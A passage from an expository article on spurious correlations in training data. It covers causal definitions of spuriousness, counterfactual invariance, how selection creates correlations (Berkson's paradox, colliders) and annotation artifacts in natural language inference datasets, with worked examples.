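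Eisenstein uses the table's intermediate cases to criticise the competency standard, under which every correlation between a single word and the label is spurious. He thinks Gardner and colleagues attribute such correlations too narrowly to "bias and priming effects" in the people who write and label the data. With both parameters at 0.9, "delicious" predicts a positive label 90% of the time because people prefer to say things directly. To meet the standard, reviewers would have to write "wasn't disappointing" as often as "was delicious", and a larger grammar would add more such conditions.

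The objection is fair to the wording that Eisenstein quotes, but less fair to the whole paper. Gardner and colleagues also mention "distributional effects in source material", giving the example of the word "amazing" in film reviews. They model all these effects as people rejecting examples, but as an approximation of the outcome, not a theory of psychology. The remaining disagreement is about what to remove. Eisenstein would concentrate on features like the food, which predict the label even though changing them doesn't change it. He argues that word meanings are generally stable, while how often people use certain combinations of words tends to vary from place to place. A model that relies on "delicious" will still do well unless people start to use the word differently or negate it more often.

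He also points out that his causal test treats "wasn't" and "delicious" alike, since changing either one changes the label. Many researchers worry more about negation because they found that models often predict a contradiction between two sentences when one contains "not".

### Necessary but not sufficient

Joshi and colleagues use two further quantities from the theory of causation to describe what is different about negation. The probability of necessity applies to examples that have the feature and the label y. It is the probability that the label would change if we replaced the feature with something else that fits. The probability of sufficiency applies to examples that have neither, and is the probability that adding the feature would change the label to y:

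PN = P(label would no longer be y without the feature | feature present, label y)

PS = P(label would become y with the feature | feature absent, label not y)

They define the spuriousness of a feature as 1 − PS, where PS is its probability of sufficiency. An irrelevant feature, such as the name of a film's director in a review, has a low probability of both necessity and sufficiency. The word "not" has a high probability of necessity but a low probability of sufficiency, so it is spurious by their definition even though a model needs it. *Probing the Probes* (2025) instead calls a feature spurious if it is predictive but not causally necessary, so "not" would not be spurious.

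Joshi and colleagues estimated the probability of necessity for three features in natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. They had a language model replace the feature in a random sample of 20 examples, then labeled the new versions themselves. The estimates were 0.8 for negation, 0.7 for word overlap between the two sentences, and 0 for punctuation. The sample is too small to distinguish 0.8 from 0.7, but the estimate for punctuation is clearly lower.

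Word overlap is a less obvious case than negation. "The doctor was paid by the actor" implies "The actor paid the doctor", and the two sentences share most of their words. Replacing "actor" with "teacher" in the second sentence breaks the implication, but replacing "The actor" with "An actor" does not. Most replacements break it, so the overlap is usually necessary. It is not sufficient, because "The doctor paid the actor" has the same words but is not implied.

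Both probabilities are averages over contexts. A film title normally has no bearing on whether a review is positive, but it does in "This movie was on a similar level as Titanic". Joshi and colleagues concede that probably every feature in language would be spurious if features had to be sufficient in every context, and they suggest accepting features with a high probability of sufficiency.

The probability of sufficiency also depends on the task. In the pizza grammar, every positive sentence without a negation contains a favourable adjective, so adding "not" always makes it negative. The probability of sufficiency is therefore 1, and negation is not spurious under the formula, even when β₊ and β₋ differ enough to make it a misleading predictor. In natural language inference, the probability is below 1 because adding "not" to a sentence about something unrelated does not produce a contradiction.

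Whether a feature is irrelevant or necessary affects how we can test a model's reliance on it. We can test for reliance on punctuation, an irrelevant feature, by changing it and seeing whether the prediction changes. But changing a necessary feature should often change the prediction, so researchers have to keep the feature and vary the rest of the sentence, which introduces new difficulties. Joshi and colleagues tested the language model RoBERTa-large on pairs of sentences that share many words but where one does not follow from the other. It was right on 93.6% of such pairs from the collection it was trained on, but on only 56.2% of those from a special test set called HANS. The HANS pairs also require understanding the passive voice and words like "probably", so the low score doesn't measure only the model's reliance on word overlap.

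Balancing the data also affected the features differently. Joshi and colleagues trained models on examples with a feature and tested them on examples without it, or the reverse, with equal numbers of each label. Accuracy was similar in both groups when the feature was two exclamation marks that the researchers had added. It was very different when the feature was word overlap, even though overlap was not correlated with the label in training. They suggest that examples with high and low overlap require different knowledge. When the sentences share most of their words, predicting the label may require knowing that "whole week" means "entire week", whereas with little overlap it may require knowing that northern Canada is cold.

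### Why independence is not enough

Counterfactual invariance is difficult to check because we rarely have the counterfactual inputs. A watermark is easy to add or remove, but Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) point out in *Beyond Reward Hacking* that it is hard to turn a response of length 100 into its counterfactual of length 50. They study reward models, which are trained on preference data to score chatbot responses, and want the scores to be invariant to length. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) calls perfect counterfactual texts "intractable" and uses a language model's rewrites as approximations. *UNMASK* (2026) uses rewriting only for features that pass a statistical screen, which takes less effort.

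Veitch and colleagues therefore look for consequences of invariance that can be observed in ordinary data. They prove that an invariant predictor's output must be independent of the attribute, either overall or among examples with the same label, depending on the causal structure. For example, a perfect muzzle detector does not use the watermark, but its output is still correlated with it in the 600 selected photographs, where it outputs "dog" for 250 of the 300 watermarked pictures and 50 of the 300 unmarked ones. Among the dogs alone, it outputs "dog" every time, with or without a watermark. For this kind of selection, the correct test is independence given the label. Veitch and colleagues also derive training penalties from these conditions, but they warn that the conditions are necessary but not sufficient for invariance.

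Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that the gap is as wide as it could be. Take an output and an attribute that are each 0 or 1. In any single case, the output can respond to the attribute in only four ways: it is always 0, it is always 1, it equals the attribute, or it is the opposite of the attribute. Now compare two populations:

| How the output responds | Output is 1 when the attribute is 0 | Output is 1 when the attribute is 1 | Cases where changing the attribute changes the output |
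| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always 0 in half the cases, always 1 in the other half | 50% | 50% | None |
| Equal in half the cases, opposite in the other half | 50% | 50% | All |

The output is independent of the attribute in both populations, and no amount of data on the two variables would distinguish one population from the other. We can get any proportion in the last column by mixing the populations. Fawkes and Evans prove more generally that no set of independence conditions limits how often changing the attribute would change the output.

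*Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) groups preferred answers to mathematical problems by length and finds that its model's average reward hardly differs between the groups, with a standard deviation of 0.03. This is good evidence that the rewards are roughly unrelated to length on average, but the reward for a particular answer could still change if somebody padded it.

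One response is to weaken the definition. Quinzan and colleagues require only that the distribution of predictions stay the same when the attribute changes, among cases that match on certain observed variables. An independence condition can guarantee this if those variables account for all the non-causal links between attribute and prediction. But the second population in the table can satisfy this weaker definition even though every individual output changes.

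Fawkes and Evans also prove that, in almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor is invariant only if it uses nothing the attribute affects. The exceptions require a coincidence, as when the attribute adds exactly 2 to a number and the predictor uses only whether that number is odd or even. So if the attribute affects every part of the input, an invariant predictor must give the same output for every input. This is a serious limitation for an attribute like a writer's mood, which could influence every word, but less so for a watermark in the corner of an image, because the predictor can still use the muzzle.

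### Does any definition avoid judgement?

Someone has to choose the attribute Z before any of these definitions can apply. Veitch and colleagues say that deciding whether a given dependence is spurious is a "problem-specific judgement", and Eisenstein argues that no meaningful definition is possible without knowledge of the subject. The direction of cause and effect can also require judgement. For example, a reviewer's opinion causes the text of a review, but if the label comes from someone who reads the review afterwards, the text causes the label.

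An experiment by Wang and colleagues shows how hard it can be to choose the attribute. They added "Yes, you are right." to the preferred response in 80% of their training pairs and to the rejected one in the other 20%, and treated the phrase as a sign of sycophancy that a reward model should ignore. In their prompts, however, the user suggests the correct answer, so the phrase is true. Somebody who wants a chatbot to confirm correct answers might reward the phrase. Wang and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that "true" causality here means what the user believes to be true.

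Most researchers decide what counts as spurious without a causal definition. Bell and Wang call the four reasons researchers usually give "pragmatic frames": relevance to the task, generalisation to new data, likeness to human reasoning, and harm. They illustrate the differences with a model that was meant to detect pneumonia in X-rays from three hospitals. It had learned to recognise a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, in slightly different positions at each hospital. We could object that the token has nothing to do with lungs, that the model would fail at another hospital, that no doctor would diagnose pneumonia this way, or that the mistakes could harm patients.

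All four objections apply to the token, but in other cases they conflict. Posts that mention minority groups are more often toxic, because those groups are frequent targets of abuse. Bell and Wang describe this correlation as stable, so a filter that used it might generalise well, but it would also penalise harmless posts by and about those groups. Human reasoning is a doubtful standard for a medical system meant to outperform doctors. Even relevance depends on the available labels. ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs, labels a picture of someone holding up a fish "tench" and has no label for "angler" or "person". Only the fish is therefore relevant, although the photographer may have cared more about the angler.

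Causal definitions separate these choices from questions that have factual answers. People can read a review and agree that changing "pizza" to "sushi" leaves its sentiment the same, whatever they want the model to do. Whether a model should use a correlation still depends on the model's purpose, whatever the result of such a test. If a website rates only films with at least 100 reviews, its model can reasonably use the fact that horror films in that group are excellent. If the website starts to rate every film, the same model will overrate the 50 poor horror films that were missing from its training data.

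## How does selection make two independent things correlated?

Selection makes two independent things correlated when the effect of one on an example's chance of being kept depends on the other. In the earlier film example, poor quality ruled out a horror film but didn't affect a romantic comedy's chances. A short formula shows which selection rules create a correlation, as well as its strength and direction.

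### The selection formula

Let z be the label-independent pattern and y the label. The selection rule s(z, y) is the probability of keeping an example with those values, and S = 1 means that somebody kept it. In the source distribution z and y are independent, so the probability that an example has both values and also survives is P(z) · P(y) · s(z, y). To get the probability among the survivors, we divide by the share of all examples that survive:

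P(z, y | S = 1) = P(z) · P(y) · s(z, y) / P(S = 1)

The rule that selected the 600 photographs in the opening example kept watermarked dogs with probability 1 and watermarked cats with probability 0.2, and it kept 60% of the pictures overall. The formula gives 0.5 × 0.5 × 1 / 0.6, or 0.42, for watermarked dogs and 0.08 for watermarked cats, which matches the counts of 250 and 50 out of 600.

Only the selection rule can link z to y here, since everything else is a separate term for each or a constant. Suppose the rule is itself a product, s(z, y) = g(z) · h(y). Then we can regroup the formula into one part that contains only z and another that contains only y, and the two remain independent. The converse also holds. If z and y are independent among the survivors, we can replace the left side with P(z | S = 1) · P(y | S = 1) and solve for the rule:

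s(z, y) = P(S = 1) · [P(z | S = 1) / P(z)] · [P(y | S = 1) / P(y)]

The first bracket depends only on z and the second only on y, so the rule is a product. The variables z and y therefore remain independent after selection exactly when the selection rule factors this way.

Selecting on the label alone therefore creates no correlation, however severe the selection. If we throw away nine dogs in ten, 25 watermarked and 25 unmarked dogs remain, and the watermark still doesn't predict the label. In *The Use of Hospital Data* (1954), Kraus used this fact to defend hospital studies of smoking and lung cancer. He imagined a million people, 60% of them smokers, with 1,000 cases of lung cancer unrelated to smoking. Half of the people with lung cancer are in hospital, compared with 0.5% of everyone else. Despite this hundredfold difference, 60% of each group of patients smoke: 300 of the 500 with lung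 cancer and 2,997 of the 4,995 others. Kraus argued that real hospitals are like this because smoking alone does not put anyone in hospital.

Selecting on both things also creates no correlation if the probability of being kept is the product of a separate factor for each. Suppose we start with 250 photographs of each combination of animal and watermark, and each photograph has to pass two independent checks. The first passes 40% of watermarked pictures and all the others, and the second passes 40% of cats and all dogs. This leaves 100 watermarked dogs, 40 watermarked cats, 250 unmarked dogs and 100 unmarked cats, so five in seven are dogs with or without the watermark. Among the rejects, the watermark and the animal are correlated, because the probability of failing at least one check is not such a product. Every unmarked reject is a cat, while 150 of the 360 watermarked rejects are dogs.

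### The odds ratio after selection

For two yes-or-no variables, the selection rule consists of four numbers. Let s₁₁ be the probability of keeping a watermarked dog, s₁₀ a watermarked cat, s₀₁ an unmarked dog and s₀₀ an unmarked cat. The odds ratio is the product of the first and last cells divided by the product of the middle two. When we put the selection formula into each cell, the separate probabilities of watermarks and dogs appear equally often above and below the line and cancel, which leaves

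odds ratio after selection = (s₁₁ · s₀₀) / (s₁₀ · s₀₁)

For the 600 photographs this is (1 × 1) / (0.2 × 0.2), or 25, as we found by counting. If the two variables were already correlated in the source, the selection multiplies their original odds ratio by the same fraction. *The Directions of Selection Bias* (Jiang and Ding, 2016) proves this more general result and describes it as well known. The formula does not include the number of examples, so larger samples do not remedy selection bias, as *Causal Inference in the Presence of Latent Variables and Selection Bias* (2013) points out.

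In a milder selection, somebody rejects 60% of the watermarked dogs from the thousand photographs and keeps everything else. That leaves 100 watermarked dogs and 250 pictures in each of the other cells. The odds ratio is 0.4 for dogs, or 2.5 for cats, and the correlation coefficient between the watermark and cats is about 0.21. Although nobody added, removed or looked for pictures of cats, 71% of watermarked pictures now show cats, compared with 50% of unmarked ones.

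The direction of the correlation can be surprising when selection favours both things. For example, a picture editor might like dogs and also like watermarks, which suggest a professional photographer. Suppose the editor keeps 80% of the watermarked dogs, 50% of the watermarked cats, 50% of the unmarked dogs and 20% of the unmarked cats.

| | All 1,000 | After rejecting 60% of watermarked dogs | Editor keeps | Editor rejects |
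| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Watermarked dogs | 250 | 100 | 200 | 50 |
| Watermarked cats | 250 | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| Unmarked dogs | 250 | 250 | 125 | 125 |
| Unmarked cats | 250 | 250 | 50 | 200 |
| Dogs among watermarked | 50% | 29% | 62% | 29% |
| Dogs among unmarked | 50% | 50% | 71% | 38% |
| Odds ratio for dogs | 1 | 0.4 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

In the editor's collection, a watermark makes a dog less likely. An unmarked picture had to have something else in its favour, and that was usually the dog. To see why the sign is negative, write a for the probability of keeping an unmarked cat, and let a watermark add b to it and a dog add c. The odds ratio after selection is then

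a(a + b + c) / ((a + b)(a + c)) = 1 − bc / ((a + b)(a + c))

which is below 1 whenever b and c have the same sign. Jiang and Ding prove that the odds ratio also falls if the watermark and the dog each multiply the odds of selection by a constant. To get a positive correlation from a selection that favours both, the two have to reinforce each other strongly, so that having both raises the chance of selection by more than the product of their separate effects.

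The last two columns also have the same odds ratio, although the two halves combined have no correlation. Someone who found the pattern in the editor's collection and then checked only the rejects would find it again, and could easily take that as confirmation.

Selection can also hide a real correlation. In another of Kraus's examples, 80% of people with lung cancer smoke, compared with 60% of everyone else, which gives an odds ratio of 2.67. But the comparison group in the hospital includes patients with other diseases that smoking causes, so among people without lung cancer, 1.4% of smokers are in the hospital and only 0.5% of non-smokers are. The selection factor is 0.5/1.4, or 0.36, which reduces the odds ratio in the hospital to 0.95. The researcher would see a smoking rate of about 80% in both groups.

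### A filter that never sees the label

Many filters have no access to the label, but they can create the same correlation if they respond to both the pattern and a core feature. Suppose 80% of the dogs have long muzzles and none of the cats do. An automatic check discards pictures in which the watermark covers part of the animal's face, which is the case for 75% of the watermarked pictures with a long muzzle and for no others. Of the 250 watermarked dogs, 200 have long muzzles, and the check discards 150 of those. That leaves 100 watermarked dogs and 250 pictures in every other cell, the same counts as when somebody rejected 60% of the watermarked dogs on purpose.

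In general, if c is the core feature, and the pattern is jointly independent of c and the label, a filter that uses only z and c has the same effect on z and y as the selection rule

s(z, y) = Σ P(c | y) · s(z, c)

where the sum runs over the values of c. The label enters through P(c | y), so the more strongly the core feature depends on the label, the more strongly the filter can tie the pattern to it. If one cat in ten also had a long muzzle, the check would discard 7.5% of the watermarked cats, and the odds ratio for cats would fall from 2.5 to about 2.3.

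The two routes to 850 photographs give the same four cell counts, but they differ in whether the watermark helps a model that also uses the muzzle. With the automatic check, the pictures without a long muzzle consist of 50 dogs and 250 cats with watermarks, and 50 dogs and 250 cats without, so a model that detects the muzzle gains nothing from the watermark. When somebody rejects 60% of the watermarked dogs regardless of muzzle, only 20 of the 50 watermarked dogs with short muzzles remain, so the watermark helps with short-muzzled animals even if the model measures muzzles perfectly. A good enough model can ignore the correlation without loss if the filter works only through core features, but may not be able to if the filter uses the label directly.

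### How many bits can selection create?

There is a limit to how much a pattern can reveal about the label after selection, and it depends only on how much of the data survives. Let α be the share of examples that somebody keeps. Then the mutual information between pattern and label among the kept examples is at most

log₂(1/α) bits

The proof starts from the selection formula, which implies that P(z, y | S = 1) divided by P(z) · P(y) equals s(z, y)/α. The probability of keeping an example, s(z, y), is at most 1, so this ratio is at most 1/α, and the average of its base-2 logarithm over the kept examples is at most log₂(1/α).

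The mutual information differs from that average because it compares the joint probability with the separate probabilities after selection, P(z | S = 1) and P(y | S = 1), instead of those in the source. To get the mutual information, we subtract from that average the mean of log₂[P(z | S = 1)/P(z)] over the kept examples, and the same for y. Both subtracted terms are relative entropies, which measure how far one distribution is from another and are never negative, so the mutual information is at most the original average.

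Selection on two fair coins can reach the limit. If we toss them many times and keep only the tosses where they match, we keep half the data, and either coin then determines the other, so the selection creates one bit of mutual information. Most selection creates less than the limit allows. Keeping 600 of the thousand photographs could have created up to 0.74 bits but created 0.35. Rejecting the watermarked dogs kept 850 photographs, which could have created up to 0.23 bits but created only 0.03.

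The limit also applies to the total across many patterns. If the patterns are independent of each other and of the label in the source, the information each one gives about the label after selection adds up to at most log₂(1/α) bits. With a thousand such patterns and half the data discarded, each gives at most a thousandth of a bit on average.

Even a small amount of mutual information can be harmful. Suppose only ten of the thousand photographs have watermarks, five on dogs and five on cats, and somebody discards the five watermarked cats. This removes 0.5% of the data and creates about 0.005 bits, but every remaining watermark is on a dog. Removing very little data can thus turn a rare pattern into a perfect predictor. The mutual information stays small because it is an average over all examples, and most of them have no watermark.

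### Berkson's hospital

The best-known example of selection making independent things correlated is Berkson's paradox, which comes from medicine. In *Limitations of the application of fourfold table analysis to hospital data*, Berkson (1946) considered whether diabetes is related to cholecystitis, an inflammation of the gall bladder. Some doctors believed it was, and were removing gall bladders to treat diabetes. Berkson showed that two unrelated diseases can appear related in hospital records.

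In *Jumping to Conclusions*, Downey works through the example with simplified admission rates. In a population of a million, 1% have diabetes and 3% have cholecystitis, independently. Either disease alone gives a person a 5% chance of being in hospital, and people with neither have a 1% chance. Someone with both stays out only if neither disease leads to admission, which has a probability of 0.95 × 0.95, so their chance of admission is 9.75%.

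| | In the population | Chance of admission | In hospital |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Both diseases | 300 | 9.75% | 29 |
| Diabetes only | 9,700 | 5% | 485 |
| Cholecystitis only | 29,700 | 5% | 1,485 |
| Neither | 960,300 | 1% | 9,603 |

In the population, 3% of diabetics have cholecystitis, the same rate as in everyone else. In the hospital, 5.7% of diabetics have it, compared with 13.4% of the other patients. The odds ratio is (0.0975 × 0.01) / (0.05 × 0.05), or 0.39. A patient without diabetes must be in the hospital for some other reason, and cholecystitis is one of the more likely reasons.

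Accounts of Berkson's paper disagree about the sign of the correlation. Downey reports that Berkson found a negative correlation in the hospital, while Jiang and Ding say that the diseases in his examples were positively associated. The choice of comparison group can explain this difference. According to Kraus, Berkson compared the diabetics with patients who had refractive errors (defects of eyesight) rather than with all the other patients. Suppose refractive errors gave people a 20% chance of being in hospital. Cholecystitis would raise this to 24%, an increase of a fifth, whereas it nearly doubles a diabetic's chance. Cholecystitis would then be present in 3.6% of the eye patients, so the 5.7% among diabetics would look high instead of low. If both groups had the same admission rate, these two percentages would be equal. *An analysis of Berkson's bias in case-control studies* likewise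 traces the bias to the way different rates of hospitalisation combine.

For about thirty years, this effect had been shown only by arithmetic. Sackett (1979), in *Bias in Analytic Research*, describes one of the first demonstrations with real people. In household interviews, random samples of the general population were asked about their illnesses and recent hospital stays, so researchers could compare everyone interviewed with those who had been in hospital. Among all 2,784 people, respiratory disease and diseases of the bones and organs of movement were almost unrelated, with an odds ratio of 1.06. Among the 257 who had been in hospital in the previous six months, the odds ratio was 4.06. For fatigue and allergic or metabolic disease, the odds ratio instead fell from 1.89 in the full sample to 0.37 in the hospital group.

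These ratios are based on few patients. Only five of the hospital patients had both respiratory and bone disease, and the usual 95% interval for the 4.06 runs from about 1.3 to 12. Only one had both fatigue and an allergic or metabolic disease, and the interval for that pair runs from 0.05 to 2.8, which includes the original 1.89. So the survey is fair evidence that the first correlation grew in the hospital, but hardly any evidence about whether the second changed. A later case involves malaria and salmonella infection, both of which bring people to hospital. Catalog of Bias' *Admission rate bias* reports that Berkson's bias reversed the association between them from one study to another.

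### Selecting on a total

Selection often applies a threshold to a total score, as when a college admits applicants whose combined marks are high enough. *Gene Regulatory Network Inference in the Presence of Selection Bias* (2025) simulates this with two measurements for each of 3,000 tumour patients, drawn independently and uniformly between 0 and 2. Keeping only the patients whose total exceeds 2 leaves 1,485, and among them the measurements are negatively correlated. In theory the correlation is −0.5, because the remaining points fill a triangle.

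We can calculate the effect exactly for two independent quantities X and Y that follow the standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Define

U = (X + Y)/√2 and V = (X − Y)/√2

These are also independent standard normal variables. Selecting on a high total means selecting on U alone, which leaves V as it was and reduces the variance of U from 1 to some smaller number v. Since X = (U + V)/√2 and Y = (U − V)/√2, each now has variance (v + 1)/2 and their covariance is (v − 1)/2. The correlation is therefore

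(v − 1) / (v + 1)

If we keep the top half, v is 1 − 2/π, or 0.36, and the correlation is −0.47. If we keep the top tenth, v is 0.17 and the correlation is −0.71. For the top hundredth, the correlation is −0.82. A stricter threshold makes the totals of the people we keep more similar. Among people with nearly the same total, a high score on one part means a low score on the other.

Selection can reverse a strongly positive correlation. Downey used the verbal and mathematics scores of about 1,400 young Americans who took the SAT, a college admission test. The correlation between the two scores was 0.73. Among the 95 people with a total of at least 1320, it was −0.33. Among those with at least 1200, it was about zero, so a researcher at a college with that threshold might conclude that the two abilities are unrelated. Among the 142 people with totals of at least 1200 but below 1300, who might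 get into a good college but not an excellent one, it was −0.84. The scores are real, but the colleges are imaginary, and real admissions depend on much besides test scores.

### Colliders

In causal terms, hospital admission is a collider, meaning a common effect of two other variables. In a causal diagram, the arrows from diabetes and cholecystitis collide at admission. A confounder is instead a common cause, with arrows leading from it to both variables. Holding a confounder fixed removes the correlation it produces, but holding a collider fixed can create one. *Graphical Models for Inference Under Outcome-Dependent Sampling* (2011) says that conditioning on a common effect "typically" induces a dependence. The qualification is necessary because selection rules that factor do not make independent variables correlated. With the two unrelated checks, survival was a collider because it depended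 on both a photograph's watermark and its species, but the two were uncorrelated among the surviving photographs.

According to the same paper, economists also use "selection bias" for what medical researchers would call confounding, where people's circumstances affect which treatment they get.

Selection can make a harmful treatment look protective, as it did in the Women's Health Initiative, a large American health study. According to Demirel, Hussain and colleagues (2025) in *Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies*, early analyses of its observational data suggested that combined hormone therapy after menopause protected women against coronary heart disease and stroke. When the study assigned the therapy at random, the risk went up. The observational part had tended to enrol women who had already been taking hormones and had got through the early period without a heart attack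 or other adverse event. Enrolment was therefore a collider, because it depended on both the treatment and its outcome, and the women harmed soon after starting therapy were missing from the treated group.

### Selection without causes

The selection formula contains no causal terms, and *Bell Correlations and Selection Bias* (Price, 2026) illustrates this with the binary digits of π and e, compared position by position. Assume that the pairs 00, 01, 10 and 11 are equally common, so that knowing a digit of one number tells us nothing about the corresponding digit of the other. If we keep only the positions where the digits are not both 1, then a 1 in either number means a 0 in the other, and the correlation is −0.5. The digits do not cause anything, so there is no collider. Price proposes the word "Correlator" for any variable that correlates others when we hold it fixed, with colliders as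 the most familiar kind.

The mathematics is the same whether or not we call this example selection, because s(z, y) can be any rule that determines which combinations count. We might object to the name because nobody has selected anything here, since the positions are just a subset that we chose to describe. Price (2026), in *Retrieving the Baby*, grants that some readers may prefer not to call it selection, but uses the example to show the logic that physical cases share.

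Price also points out that selection can happen before the examples exist. He imagines a laboratory that breeds only white mice, and two rare diseases that both depend on the genes for white hair. Among mice of all colours the diseases are correlated, because only white mice get them, but this correlation does not appear among the laboratory's mice. The laboratory selects by breeding only white mice, without discarding any others. Similarly, a program that generates artificial photographs but never a watermarked one of a cat produces the same collection as a person who discards watermarked cat photographs. The source distribution is then partly hypothetical, and someone has to specify what it would have been.

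This makes the idea of selection very broad. Price's minimal test for selection bias requires only a larger collection and a smaller one whose correlations differ. But we can present almost any correlation that way. In the agency example, a confounder linked watermarks to dogs, so that 80% of the watermarked pictures and 20% of the others showed dogs. Yet we could get the same proportions from photographs with independent watermarks, by keeping all the watermarked dogs and unmarked cats and a quarter of the rest. In general, we can turn independent variables into any correlated pair with the same separate probabilities, by keeping each combination in proportion to

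P(z, y) / (P(z) · P(y))

as long as this ratio has an upper limit. Gardner and colleagues' model of people rejecting examples makes use of this freedom. But it also means that, as with the PASCAL horse tags, the finished data cannot tell us whether any selection took place. In *Retrieving the Baby*, Price himself says that he will later need stricter conditions: a "natural" larger collection and a real physical process that selects from it. For training data this seems the right standard, and it means finding out how the collection came about.

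Price wants to explain puzzling correlations between measurements on distant quantum particles, which he attributes to how physicists prepare the particles. The example with π and e doesn't depend on whether he is right about quantum physics.

### How selection moves averages

The same reasoning tells us how selection changes the average of any trait, including traits that nobody looked at. Let t be the trait and w the keep weight, which is the probability of keeping an example. The average of t among the kept examples is E[t · w] / E[w], where E is the average over the source. Subtracting the original average gives

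E[t | S = 1] − E[t] = (E[t · w] − E[t] · E[w]) / E[w] = Cov(t, w) / E[w]

So the change equals the covariance between the trait and the weight, divided by the average weight. Evolutionary biologists use this identity with the number of offspring as the weight, and call it part of the Price equation, after George Price. The weight can also be the number of copies of an example in a training set, or an importance assigned to the example, as in reweighting methods meant to undo a selection.

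If the trait is the watermark, with 1 for present and 0 for absent, and selection again rejects 60% of the watermarked dogs, the average weight is 0.85 and the covariance is −0.075. The share of watermarked pictures therefore falls by 0.088, from 50% to 41%. The identity can also be applied to each species separately. Among the dogs, the average weight is 0.7 and the covariance is −0.15, so the share with watermarks falls by 0.21, to 29%. Every cat picture has the same weight, so the share among the cats stays at 50%. A yes-or-no pattern becomes correlated with the label exactly when selection changes the pattern's average by different amounts for different labels.

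Rejecting the watermarked dogs can also change how common other traits are, even if the person rejecting them didn't notice those traits. If 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats were photographed outdoors, regardless of watermarks, then half of the original thousand pictures are outdoor scenes, but only 45% of the remaining 850 are.

The share of data that survives, α, also limits these changes. A covariance cannot exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of the keep weight is at most √(α(1 − α)). Selection can therefore move a trait's average by at most √((1 − α)/α) of the trait's standard deviation. This limit is one standard deviation if half the data survive and about a tenth of one if 99% survive.

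## How do the people who collect data create such correlations?

The people who collect data create such correlations when the label they have in mind influences the words they write or the examples they keep. They can do this without intending to or noticing. A well-known case is SNLI, a large collection of sentence pairs for natural language inference. Its creators showed online workers the caption of a photograph, called the premise, and asked them to write three sentences, called hypotheses. One had to be definitely true given the caption (entailment), one possibly true (neutral), and one definitely false (contradiction).

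Each caption therefore comes with all three labels, so the caption alone carries no information about the label, but the hypothesis alone carries a lot. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It was right on 67% of the SNLI test set, compared with 34% for always guessing the most common label. On the two test sets of MultiNLI, a later collection with more varied texts, it was right on 54% and 52%, compared with 35% for guessing.

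Gururangan and colleagues called the patterns behind this result annotation artifacts, and attributed them to the shortcuts people take when they have to write many sentences quickly. An easy way to write a true sentence is to replace "dog" with "animal", or to delete part of the caption. In 8.8% of entailed hypotheses, every word came from the caption, compared with 0.2% of the others. For a neutral sentence, workers often added a detail such as "tall" or a purpose. For a contradiction, they wrote "nobody" or "no", or described the people in the picture as sleeping. "Cat" also signals a contradiction, probably because many of the photographs show dogs.

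The instructions may also have contributed. Their example used a caption about two dogs running through a field, with "There are animals outdoors" as the entailed sentence and a neutral sentence about puppies running "to catch a stick". In the finished dataset, "animal" and "outdoors" are among the five words most strongly associated with entailment, and purpose clauses are a sign of a neutral sentence.

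To see how much models benefited from the artifacts, Gururangan and colleagues split the test set into examples their classifier got right without the caption and examples it got wrong. The best of three leading models at the time got 93.4% of the first group right and 72.7% of the second. Some examples in the second group may be hard for other reasons, so the artifacts may not explain the whole gap.

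### A collector who throws examples back

Gardner and colleagues, who introduced the competency standard, model such habits as rejecting some of the examples drawn. Suppose a collector draws film reviews from a source where a share f of reviews contain the word "amazing", and half are positive whether or not they contain it. If a review contains "amazing" and is negative, the collector discards it with probability r and draws again. The collector keeps all other reviews.

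Let x mean that the word is present, and y = 1 that the review is positive. The collector can end up with a positive "amazing" review in two ways. The first draw is one, with probability f/2, or the collector throws the first draw back, with probability fr/2, and gets one later. So

P(y = 1, x) = f/2 + (fr/2) · P(y = 1, x), which gives P(y = 1, x) = f / (2 − fr)

The same reasoning applies to all reviews with the word, whatever their label:

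P(x) = f/2 + f(1 − r)/2 + (fr/2) · P(x), which gives P(x) = f(2 − r) / (2 − fr)

Dividing the first result by the second, we get

P(y = 1 | x) = 1 / (2 − r)

The frequency f cancels, so the same r produces the same bias in rare and common words. We can check the result by counting. Of 200 reviews with "amazing", 100 are negative, and if r is 0.5, the collector rejects 50 of those. That leaves 100 positive reviews out of 150, or 1/1.5 = 2/3. Rejecting 60% of the watermarked dogs, as in the earlier example, is the same model with r = 0.6.

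SNLI has three labels, so if a collector is equally reluctant to accept the word with either of the other two, the formula becomes 1/(3 − 2r). Proebsting and Poliak (2025), in *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text*, examined hypotheses for about a third of SNLI's training captions and found that 93% of the hypotheses containing "Nobody" were contradictions (r = 0.96). *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling* (2025) reports that the phrase "nobody is" occurs only in contradictions, which corresponds to r = 1.

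### Why more data does not help

Suppose n of the collected reviews contain "amazing". Each is positive with probability 1/(2 − r), so the share of positive ones among them has a variance of

(1 − r) / ((2 − r)² · n)

The paper's variance formula has an extra square on the fraction (1 − r)/(2 − r)². This must be a slip, because at r = 0 it would give a fair coin a variance of 1/(16n) instead of 1/(4n). Gardner and colleagues' conclusion still holds, since both versions shrink as n grows. More data from the same collector brings the observed share closer to 1/(2 − r), which is a half only when r is zero.

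If r is 0.1, for example, the share approaches 52.6%. With 100 occurrences, the standard deviation is 5 percentage points, so we could easily see 50% and miss the bias. With 10,000 occurrences, the standard deviation falls to half a point, which makes the bias obvious.

Gardner and colleagues turn this into a significance test. If p̂ is the observed share, they calculate

z = (p̂ − 1/2) / √(1/(4n))

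and conclude that there is a bias if z exceeds a threshold z*. The expected share exceeds a half by r/(2(2 − r)), so it reaches the threshold when

n = (z* · (2 − r) / r)²

At the one-sided 1% level, z* is 2.33, and for r = 0.1 we need about 1,950 occurrences. But testing 28,000 words at that level should produce about 280 false positives. Gardner and colleagues therefore use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 1% by the number of words tested and raises z* to 4.96.

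| Rejection probability r | Share of positive reviews | Occurrences needed for one word | Occurrences needed when testing 28,000 words |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 66.7% | 49 | 220 |
| 0.1 | 52.6% | 1,950 | 8,900 |
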